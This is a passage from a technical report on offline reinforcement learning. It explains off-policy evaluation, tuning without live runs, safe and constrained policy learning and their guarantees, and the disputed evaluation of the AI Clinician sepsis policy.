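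If Q̂ is correct but the behaviour probabilities are wrong, the errors average out to zero and the wrong weights do no harm. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this as giving good estimates if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known. For sequences, Jiang and Li's estimator applies the correction backwards from the last step, with the corrected estimate for the next state in the target:

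estimateₜ = Q̂(sₜ, π) + wₜ × ( rₜ + γ estimateₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The weights still multiply over a long episode, so the variance stays large if Q̂ is inaccurate. It can even exceed the variance of plain importance sampling, which is the same formula with Q̂ = 0. With Q̂ = 0, each treated patient contributes 2 × 3 = 6. If Q̂ values the treatment at 10, each treated patient's correction is 2 × (3 − 10) = −14, and the estimate varies more from log to log. Kallus and Uehara point out that doubly robust estimates can do worse than both plain and self-normalised importance sampling when the Q-function is misspecified.

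Using the same data to fit Q̂ and to correct it can also introduce bias. Jiang and Li address this by splitting the data into k parts, using each part to correct a Q̂ fitted to the other parts, and averaging the resulting estimates.

### Estimating visitation ratios

The DICE family (distribution correction estimation) weights single steps instead of trajectories. Its formula is

J(π) = 1 / (1 − γ) × average over the log of [ w(s, a) × r ],

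where w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) is the ratio whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient. If all 20 decisions in the earlier example arise in the same state, the ratio is 2 for the new policy's action and 0 for the other. Half of all logged steps then contribute to the estimate.

d^π is unknown because the policy has never run. DICE methods therefore rely on a balance condition. The share of time a policy spends in a state must equal the share from episodes starting there plus the share from arrivals from other states. The methods look for ratios that make the reweighted log satisfy this condition. DualDICE, for example, trains the ratios against a second function optimized to expose violations.

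This search can be unstable. Yang, Nachum and colleagues showed in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (2020) that the DICE estimators then known were versions of one linear program, and that choosing among them involves a trade-off between stable optimisation and low bias. No set of ratios can supply information about states missing from the log.

| Estimator | What it relies on | Typical failure |
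|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Behaviour probabilities, and matching trajectories | Enormous variance over many steps |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Coverage, and a suitable class of Q-functions | Confident overestimates of untried actions |
| Doubly robust | Good behaviour probabilities or a good Q-function | High variance in long episodes, especially with a poor Q-function |
| DICE | The Markov property, coverage and a suitable class of ratios | Unstable or biased ratios |

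All four also assume that the log has no hidden confounders. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, all of them would estimate the recovery rate without the drug at 75%, when it is really 55%.

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that differing experimental conditions make it hard for practitioners to pick a reliable estimator, although researchers often assume doubly robust methods are best.

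### Choosing an estimator, then a policy

FQE, DICE and model-based evaluation have their own hyperparameters, such as network size and learning rate, and different choices can produce very different value estimates for the same policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ask who tunes these hyperparameters if the evaluation methods are used to tune training.

Their answer, LSTD-Tournament, tests candidate Q-functions for the same policy against each other. For each candidate Qᵢ, it calculates

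the largest, over all candidates Qⱼ, of | average of [ Qⱼ(s, a) × ( Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ Qᵢ(s′, π) ) ] |,

and selects the candidate with the lowest result. Because the errors are averaged before the absolute value is taken, luck cancels out. In the example with the good and bad states, the correct values score 0 and the wrong ones 6.25, so the tournament picks the right candidate. An older method with similar aims, BVFT, needs 16 times as much data to halve its guaranteed error, while LSTD-Tournament needs four times as much.

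LSTD-Tournament's guarantee weakens when candidates are nearly identical, as they may be when they differ only by a small change to a setting. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore multiply each error by the difference between two candidates and subtract a penalty based on the size of that difference. In their tests, the simplest version of this method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about as good on a second benchmark. Their guarantees are relative to the best candidate, so the selected Q-function may still be badly wrong if every candidate is.

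Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return introduces another error, the same bias that Q-learning gets from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If 20 policies would all earn 50, and the estimates of their returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will average about 69. With 100 policies, it will average about 75.

When developers select the policy with the highest estimated return, they can reduce the selection bias in that estimate by estimating the return again on a part of the log that they used neither for training nor for selection. The new estimate doesn't benefit from lucky errors in the selection data, but errors from a hidden confounder or a missing action will remain because they are the same in every part of the log.

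Some studies judge policies by the critic's own value estimates. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies when to hold buses at stops, first tuned its method by running policies in a simulated "real environment". It then tried a safer procedure that ranked policies by their average critic value at the end of training. Tests of 100 simulated episodes per policy showed that this ranking was good enough to find one that performed well. Ranking policies this way would be dangerous with ordinary algorithms, whose critics overestimated returns on Hopper by millions.

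### How researchers tuned published results

Many papers on offline learning avoid these problems by tuning with live runs. Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings:

- Developers train one policy and deploy it without further changes.
- They train several policies and use live tests to choose one before deployment.
- They train several policies and choose among them after deployment.
- They train one policy and continue training it on live data.

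They found that most earlier research implicitly belongs to the second group, although papers rarely report how many live tests the tuning used. Some papers also use different ranges of settings for different tasks, which amounts to proposing a new method for each task. Published scores therefore partly reflect how much tuning each method received.

Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol that counts these tests:

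1. Fix the range of every setting in advance, and use the same ranges for all datasets.
2. Train policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges (20 in their experiments), and record many test episodes for each.
3. Draw eight of the policies and simulate a search for the best one. Each trial reveals the return of a single episode, and the search favours policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
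4. After each trial, note the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat the search 500 times and average the results.

This produces a curve showing how well a method performs after one, ten or a hundred live episodes. Older papers usually report only the end of the curve where tuning is unlimited.

The protocol changed the ranking of methods, with ReBRAC and IQL ahead overall. The model-based methods did poorly outside the running robots. They had looked strong in their original papers, which tested them only on those robots. Jackson and colleagues also cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who had concluded that cloning beat the other methods they tested when live evaluations were limited.

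More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On medium-quality Hopper data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum return. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose a reliable policy always scores 90, while a distractor scores 100 half the time and 20 otherwise. After one episode each, the distractor has a 50% chance of looking better. With three such distractors, each tested for one episode, the chance that at least one looks better rises to 87.5%. Testing the same policies repeatedly would correct the mistake but would require more live episodes.

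### Tuning without live runs

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, try to remove live tuning altogether. Their method TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) works with existing algorithms in three steps:

1. Train a group of environment models on the log, and choose their settings by a measure called posterior information loss.
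2. Train a policy with each candidate setting of the offline algorithm, and run it in the models.
3. Choose the setting whose policy has the highest median return across these runs.

For the models that Fellows and colleagues use, posterior information loss is the sum of the models' squared prediction error and their disagreement with each other, both scaled by the noise in the data. The researchers look for settings that make the sum small and its two parts roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the disagreement, the models are overconfident.

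They also prove that this loss limits how far a Bayesian policy can fall short of the optimum. But the bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.001 still allows a shortfall 62% as large as the maximum. The theorem also uses the prediction error in states the policies would visit, but in practice the researchers measure it on the logged data. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for certifying a policy.

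In the experiments, TOReL's predicted returns had a strong (above 0.5) and statistically significant positive correlation with true returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. That count includes one task with a p-value printed as 0.05, right at the threshold. Results depended on the algorithm, and TOReL met this standard on seven of eight tasks with ReBRAC but only two of eight with IQL. On one MOReL task, the correlation was significantly negative (−0.53), so higher predictions tended to go with worse policies.

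Ten of the tasks also allowed a comparison with standard estimators.

| Method | Tasks with a strong, significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| TOReL | 6 of 10 |
| FQE | 4 of 10 |
| Doubly robust | 1 of 10 |
| Importance sampling | 1 of 10 |
| DualDICE | 0 of 10 |

Importance sampling also had a strong negative correlation on two tasks. TOReL's lead over FQE is small, and FQE had the higher correlation on three of the ten. Fellows and colleagues report that the settings selected using TOReL did at least as well as those selected using the other estimators on every dataset, but they were unable to repeat the roughly 2,000 runs to measure the uncertainty. The comparison favored the standard estimators in one respect, because their own settings came from earlier work that had tuned them with live data.

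TOReL needed much less live interaction than Jackson and colleagues' search, which took between 5,000 and 36,000 live samples to match it on four ReBRAC tasks and never matched it on a fifth within the budget. However, TOReL's models used hand-coded rules for when an episode ends, so the procedure relied on some knowledge of the real environment.

A good ranking doesn't reliably predict the return, so Fellows and colleagues offer a second method, SOReL, which trains its own Bayesian policy and predicts its return from the same kind of models. They tested it on highly varied logs that they had collected themselves. On HalfCheetah, its predictions were wrong by 120 on average, compared with 470 for FQE, counting only the cases where the two parts of the information loss were in balance. On Hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. With small HalfCheetah logs, the parts were out of balance and the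 range of predicted returns was wide, which correctly indicated that the policy should not be deployed. The results are encouraging, but narrow logs would be a harder test.

### Checks before full deployment

A developer can use estimates from the log to reject bad policies, but needs information from outside the log for stronger evidence. Three kinds of check provide it, each riskier than the last.

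Experts can review the policy's choices in a sample of recorded situations, preferably including those where it departs most from past practice. A doctor, for example, will notice a dose ten times too high, or a policy that withholds treatment because someone coded the reward with the wrong sign. Review is much less informative about small departures, because a doctor may prefer a familiar choice to a better unfamiliar one. Reviewing single decisions also reveals little about the outcome of a long series of them.

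In shadow running, the policy receives live data and records what it would do, while people or the old controller stay in charge. This can reveal missing or delayed inputs, patients unlike those in the log, and how often the policy disagrees with current practice. But the outcomes still follow from the old decisions, so shadow running mainly produces a new log with the same gaps. If a treatment involves 20 decisions and the policy has an independent 95% chance of agreeing with the doctors on each, it agrees on all 20 in only about 36% of cases, and those may well be the easy ones.

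A small monitored trial lets the policy act, with a supervisor who can override it and rules for stopping early. Of the three methods, only this one shows the consequences of the policy's own actions, including the unfamiliar states they lead to. Assigning cases at random to the policy or to normal practice also prevents hidden confounders from distorting the comparison.

The main limitation of a supervised trial is its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in recovery from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 1,470 patients in each group. If none of 300 patients is seriously injured, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only injury rates above about 1%. If the supervisor often steps in, the trial measures the policy and supervisor together, and the results may not hold once the supervisor leaves. They also may not hold if the developer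 retrains the policy after the trial, because nobody has tested the new version.

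## Can a policy learned from logs be guaranteed to be safe?

A trial can test a policy only by running it, so researchers have looked for guarantees that a developer can get from the log beforehand. Such guarantees exist, but each covers one particular meaning of "safe" and depends on assumptions that the developer can't confirm from the log.

A policy that stays close to the data can still be unsafe. It can preserve dangerous habits, like the operators' unsafe shortcut in the earlier example, or rule out a safe action that the log lacks. Suppose a warehouse floor is sometimes wet, and the only safe response for a forklift is to stop and wait, which no driver ever did. A method that allows only logged actions can't make the forklift stop, and a pessimistic method gives stopping a low value because the log has no examples of it.

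The guarantees in the literature are that the new policy will perform no worse than the old one, that average harm will stay below a limit, or that the system will stay out of forbidden states.

### No worse than the old policy

Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

J(new policy) ≥ J(old policy) − ζ,

where ζ (zeta) is a small allowed shortfall. High-confidence policy improvement does this by using importance sampling to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's return. If the old policy earns 50 and the new one has an estimated return of 60 but a lower bound of 47, the developer keeps the old policy. The method needs no model of the environment, but the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

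*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed SPIBB, a method that falls back on the old policy wherever data are scarce. It counts how often each action occurs in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action as often as the old policy did. The remaining probability goes to the best of the well-recorded actions. The following example applies the rule to one state, with a threshold of 10.

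| Action | Old policy | Uses in the log | Estimated value | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 120 | 5 | 0% |
| B | 38% | 76 | 6 | 98% |
| C | 2% | 4 | 9 | 2% |

Ordinary Q-learning would always choose C on the strength of four examples.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. They generated a dataset, trained a policy and measured its return, and repeated this 100,000 times. The old policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning beat the old policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even from large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. With a threshold of 20, even the worst 1% of SPIBB's policies performed no worse than the old policy, and with large datasets SPIBB came close to the optimum.

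These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With a threshold of 20, 95% confidence and the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the main term in the formula for ζ is about 128. No policy in the grid can earn more than 1, so the guarantee is empty. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million uses. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version, which learned to steer a simulated helicopter more reliably than ordinary DQN. The proof doesn't cover this version because it replaces exact counts with a measure of similarity to logged cases.

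Later work relaxes some of the requirements. SPIBB needs to know the old policy's probabilities, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for finite problems when the learner estimates those probabilities from the log. Wei, Peng and colleagues designed the WSAC algorithm to improve on any chosen reference policy using data with limited coverage, and it uses approximate value functions instead of tables.

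A more basic weakness is that "no worse" refers to average return. If the old policy injures one patient in 50, a new policy can satisfy the guarantee and injure just as many. It can injure more if the reward doesn't include injuries or if gains on other outcomes offset them.

### Harm below a limit

Constrained methods look for the policy with the highest return J_R(π) among those whose expected constraint cost J_C(π) stays within a limit c. Most methods turn this into a single objective, called the Lagrangian:

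J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − c ).

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much harm lowers a policy's score. The learner searches for the policy with the highest score at the current λ, then raises λ if that policy's harm exceeds the limit and lowers λ if the harm is below the limit.

Suppose the cost limit is 20. A fast policy has a return of 10 and a cost of 30, while a slow one has a return of 6 and a cost of 10. At λ = 0.1, the fast policy scores 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9 and the slow one 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 7. The fast policy scores higher but breaks the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 0.3, the scores are 7 and 9, and the learner switches to the slow policy.

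An offline learner has only an estimate of the cost. If it estimates the fast policy's cost at 18 when its true cost is 30, the limit appears to be met, λ falls to zero, and the learner keeps the policy. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru et al., 2022) explains why this is worse than an error in the reward. Adding 5 to every estimated return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the learner compares the estimated cost directly with a fixed limit. Overestimating the cost only sacrifices some reward.

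Searching through more policies makes it more likely that one will appear to meet a cost limit only because its cost was underestimated. Suppose 20 policies each have a true cost of 25, the limit is 20, and the cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one does is 97%. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* names biased cost estimates as a cause of violations more generally, whenever a policy is learned from other policies' data.

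Pessimism about reward does not fix this, because caution about harm means using the high end of the plausible costs. COptiDICE does so in four steps:

1. Estimate visitation ratios, as in the DICE methods for off-policy evaluation, for a policy that maximises reward minus λ times cost without straying too far from the log.
2. Reweight the logged transitions to make that policy's estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the weights within a distance ε of the original log.
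3. Raise λ if this high estimate exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Train the final policy by weighted cloning, with the ratios as weights.

A larger ε gives a more cautious policy.

Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.10. When the policy that collected the data had a cost of 0.11, every other method they tested exceeded the limit severely. Staying close to the data helped these methods earn more reward but kept them close to a policy that exceeded the limit. COptiDICE generally met the limit, although it gave up some reward when data were scarce.

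### Results on the DSRL benchmark

COptiDICE did much worse on DSRL, the standard benchmark for safe offline learning. DSRL provides logs of simulated robots in which every transition is labelled with a cost. Some robots must run without exceeding a speed limit, while others must reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without running into hazards.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compared methods on 15 of the tasks. A policy passed if its average cost per episode was within the limit, which was 20 for the running robots and 25 for the others. Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) works like Decision Transformer, except that the user requests a cost as well as a return. CPQ assigns high costs to unsafe or unfamiliar actions.

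| Method | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 2 of 15 |
| CPQ | 4 of 15 |
| CDT | 5 of 15 |
| Cloning only the trajectories that met the limit | 12 of 15 |
| Certified safety curation | 12 of 15 |

Requesting a lower cost did little to keep CDT within the cost limit. It exceeded the limit on eight navigation tasks even when Haroon and Fleming requested a fifth of the allowed cost. Cloning only safe trajectories worked better, but it also lowered the reward. In one goal-reaching task, it reduced the average cost from 37 to 13 and the reward from 17 to 10.

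Newer methods have done better. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a larger selection of DSRL tasks, its own method was safe on 36, compared with 27 for the best competitor, 16 for CDT and 2 for COptiDICE. Some of these policies are safe mainly because they do very little. On two button-pressing tasks, the new method's normalised reward was slightly below zero. Another method earned almost 0.5 on both, but its safety costs were more than 33 times the limit.

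A single trade-off between reward and cost also works badly in states that are already dangerous, where there may be no action that satisfies the limit. In *Divide and Conquer*, Zhu, Ying and Wei propose SEVPO, a method that uses conservative cost estimates to identify the safe states and maximises reward under the constraint there. In other states, it ignores reward and looks for the lowest-cost way back to a safe state. They report that SEVPO outperformed earlier methods on data of varying quality. They also used it to train a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, for changing environments from offline data alone. The robot trial is evidence that the method can run on real hardware, but a demonstration can't establish how often the robot would fail.

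### Certifying the training data

All of these constrained methods need a cost for every transition, which may be hard to define. Haroon and Fleming's own method, published in September 2026, replaces it with two simpler judgements:

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns from these comparisons to score states.
2. The average score over each trajectory ranks all the trajectories in the log.
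3. The labeller says whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories exceeded the cost limit.
4. A statistical test uses these answers to find a cut-off above which at most 25% of the trajectories are unsafe.
5. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the trajectories above the cut-off.

If no cut-off passes the test, the procedure issues no certificate and selects a cautious set of trajectories instead. Only four of the 15 tasks received a certificate, although 12 policies met the limit on average.

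The certificate allows a 10% chance that both the procedure issues a certificate and the selected data are too unsafe. This doesn't mean 90% of certificates are correct. On a running robot called Ant, fewer than 1% of repeated random draws of 200 trajectories produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the certificate together with how often a dataset would pass.

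The guarantee also covers only the training data, not the policy. On a task with a swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. On two other tasks, even cloning only safe trajectories produced unsafe policies. Good data still seem to help, since CDT met the limit in all 36 runs when trained on selections from the four certified tasks. But the labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function, and human labellers would probably make more mistakes.

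### Staying out of forbidden states

A limit on average cost permits some violations. For a robot near a cliff, a more natural requirement is that it never falls off. A shield enforces this kind of rule by removing dangerous actions before the policy chooses one.

Shields usually require a model of the environment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from the log:

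1. For each action in each state, estimate the probability of every possible next state, with a margin of error.
2. Mark the unsafe states and the target states.
3. Calculate the worst probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target that is consistent with these margins, assuming the best possible actions afterwards.
4. Remove every action for which this probability exceeds a threshold θ (theta).
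5. Remove the same actions from the old policy, then run SPIBB with the actions that remain.

The margin for an action with N uses in the log is √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)), where δ is the allowed chance of error for one transition. Suppose δ = 0.001, θ = 20%, and an action leads either straight to the target or into a trap. If 4 of 100 logged uses ended in the trap, the margin is 19.5 percentage points and the worst-case chance of the trap is 23.5%, which is above θ, so the shield removes the action. If 40 of 1,000 uses did, the worst case is 10.2% and the action stays.

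The fifth step removes a weakness of SPIBB, which copies the old policy where data are scarce even if that policy is dangerous there. Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and a second improvement method, each with and without a shield, in 1,000 runs on each of four small problems. Shielded methods generally did better with little data, especially in their worst runs, but the shield made little difference with plenty of data. In a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

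Even a correct shield doesn't keep the total risk below θ, because it doesn't count risks the policy has already taken. Suppose one action earns a reward but has a 10% chance of ending in a trap, and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. A second action leads safely to the target. With θ = 20%, the shield allows the risky action every time, since a safe route remains available afterwards. A policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of ending in the trap. Galesloot and colleagues used a threshold of 20% in three of the four problems and 1% in the other, Pacman.

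For systems that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, which gives each state a number B that is zero or higher if the system can stay safe from there. For a car approaching a wall, B could be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so at 15 metres from the wall B is 5. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres, so B is −25 and the car can no longer stop before the wall. A controller keeps the car safe by limiting how fast B can fall as it approaches zero.

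Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn such a function from logs. The central rule is

B(s) = min( ℓ(s), B(s′) ),

where ℓ(s) is the current safety margin and is negative once the system has failed. If a trajectory has margins of 5, 3 and −1, all three states receive a value of −1, so the function gives warning two steps before the failure. Like implicit Q-learning, the method uses an expectile to favour the best logged actions without evaluating unlogged ones. When the system runs, a cloned policy proposes an action and a filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. The filter also needs to predict how actions affect the state, for which it uses a model learned from the log.

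Tayal and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated ground vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle.

| Method | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 48.9% |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% |
| Cloning with the learned barrier | 98.3% |
| The same, with the true equations of motion in the filter | 99.5% |

This is a large improvement over cloning, but the vehicle still fails about once in 58 episodes. The safety proof assumes that the barrier function and the predictions are exact, and Tayal and colleagues state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate.

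### What the guarantees assume

| Guarantee | What the designer must specify correctly | What the data must provide |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old policy | A reward that includes everything important, and an old policy that is acceptable | Enough uses of an action before the policy may take it more often |
| Average harm below a limit | The cost function and the limit | Coverage of the new policy's states and actions, including the harmful outcomes |
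| Shield | The unsafe states, the target states and every transition that can occur | Enough uses of each action to narrow the margins, so that every state keeps at least one permitted action |
| Barrier function | The failure states and the safety margin | Safe actions near the edge of danger, and enough data to predict the effects of actions |

All four also assume that the log has no hidden confounders and that the environment hasn't changed since the log was recorded. If wear reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 10 to 12.5 metres. At 12 metres from the wall, the old barrier function still gives a value of 2, but the car can no longer stop in time. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) notes that safe offline methods depend heavily on their datasets and struggle in unfamiliar situations. According to *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic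 for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, unfamiliar states and actions can lead to either violations or excessive caution.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still cause occasional disasters. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise such limits because they don't account for rare events with severe consequences. Suppose one policy has a cost of 20 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the rest. Both average 20, but if a sample of episodes contains no disasters, the second policy appears to have no cost.

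The earlier limit of about 1%, from a trial in which none of 300 patients was injured, is the highest accident rate plausible at 95% confidence. If a policy has probability p of causing an accident in each use, and uses are independent, the chance of n uses without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 patients, (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.00994. A policy with that rate would average about 100 accidents in 10,000 uses.

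| Accident rate to rule out | Accident-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

A single accident raises the requirement. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 then takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

The bound applies only to the policy that was run, under the conditions of the trials, so a developer who retrains the policy has to start the count again from zero. Old records can't easily replace the new trials. In the earlier example with 20 decisions, it would take a log of about 315 million trajectories to find 300 that match the new policy at every decision.

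## What has happened when such policies were tried on patients and machines?

The evidence for policies trained on logs varies greatly in strength. It may come from an estimate based on old records, a simulator, shadow running, or a live demonstration with the policy in control. A controlled live trial also compares the policy with normal practice under the same conditions. In sepsis treatment and nuclear fusion, two fields with detailed examples, a policy's apparent performance depends heavily on how researchers test it.

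### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The best combination of doses for each patient is uncertain, and doctors' practice varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the AI Clinician, a policy for choosing both doses that was learned from hospital records.

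Their training data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. It provided 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis, and 80% of these went into building the policy:

1. Split each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. Each step has 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Group similar steps into 750 patient states, and add two final states for death and discharge.
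3. Divide the fluid dose and the vasopressor dose into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leave out transitions seen fewer than five times, and turn the counts into probabilities.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient is still alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient dies, with γ = 0.99.
6. Calculate the value of a policy in this model, switch each state to the action with the highest value, and repeat until nothing changes.

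The training set is small for a model of this size. Patients averaged about 14 steps, so it contains about 197,000 steps. If these were spread evenly over the 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action, each combination would have 10 or 11 examples, but doctors' real choices are much less even. Leaving out rare transitions acts as a policy constraint, because the AI Clinician can then choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often to similar patients.

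Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model from different samples of the data. They estimated each policy's return on the remaining 20% of admissions by weighted (self-normalised) importance sampling and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested it on a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 US intensive care units. This database had no 90-day outcomes, so they used death in hospital instead.

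On the second database, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors more often, so patients would have received them 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments had a reliably higher value than the doctors' treatments.

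By a rough calculation, the claimed improvement would mean cutting hospital deaths by about half or more. For a patient with all 18 possible steps, discounting reduces the reward for survival to 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. If every patient had 18 steps, the doctors' return would be 0.843 × (83.6 − 16.4) = 56.6, close to the reported 56.9. By the same calculation, a value of 84.5 means that nobody would have died. Rewards in shorter records are discounted less, so the implied death rate could be above zero, but even without any discounting, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of less than 8%.

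Komorowski and colleagues write that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce deaths from sepsis with new treatments had failed. It therefore seems much more likely that the estimate is too high than that better doses of two familiar treatments would have saved at least half of the patients who died.

As further evidence, the paper reports that patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate, and that the rate rose as doses moved further from the recommendations in either direction. But this pattern can arise even if the doses make no difference. Suppose 800 patients have mild sepsis and 200 have severe sepsis, with death rates of 5% and 40% whatever the dose. Mild cases need little treatment, so doctors and the policy agree on 90% of them but on only 20% of severe cases.

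| Patients | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose matched the policy | 720 | 40 | 52 | 7% |
| Dose differed | 80 | 160 | 68 | 28% |

Matching the policy looks four times as safe, although no dose saves anyone in this example. Researchers can correct for severity as far as it was recorded, but unrecorded bedside judgements remain hidden confounders.

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because they consider further treatment futile, so a learning algorithm could wrongly attribute the deaths to stopping the drug, or learn to stop it in similar patients. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within 24 hours of the period's end. Such a simple rule could not remove less clear-cut decisions of the same kind.

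### The dispute over the evaluation

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that Komorowski and colleagues' original paper had estimated the value of a policy that never gives drugs. This policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Since withholding all treatment from patients with sepsis is dangerous, Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

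Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. They argue that a policy can therefore score well by acting differently from doctors when patients are very ill. Suppose doctors treat 900 mild cases and 100 severe ones, with death rates of 5% and 60%, so 10.5% of all patients die. A new policy copies the doctors on mild cases but chooses a treatment for severe cases that hardly any doctor ever gave. Almost none of the severe cases in the log then get much weight, so the policy's estimated death rate is close to 5%, however bad its treatment of severe cases is.

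Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the policy without drugs is a special case because its estimate uses only patients who never received a drug, and these are the healthiest. If the evaluation of the AI Clinician had the same bias towards untreated patients, they would have expected the AI Clinician to recommend no treatment most of the time, but it gives more vasopressor than the doctors do.

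This explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the estimator can rate a dangerous policy above the doctors. The AI Clinician's high doses show that it did not simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients who received matching treatment may still have been unrepresentative. If doctors and the policy agreed on 60% of steps, independently from one step to the next, only about 60 of the 79,073 patients would match at all 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other actions. A single disagreement therefore leaves a patient in the estimate, but usually with much less weight.

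In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also defended the model itself by using it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the simulated stays lasted about as long as the real ones. This is a good check of the model under ordinary practice, but a much weaker check of its predictions for the AI Clinician, whose policy relies on transitions that are less common in the data.

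They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. They see this as evidence that the AI Clinician does not recommend actions that doctors almost never take. In the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received it. Common actions can be mistaken too. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's authors, warns that AI systems can replicate bad practices if people use them improperly.

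Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. These patients were much sicker, with a death rate of 40%. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a death rate of about 30%. However, for one patient whose records they examined, the policy recommended no treatment for many hours while blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg.

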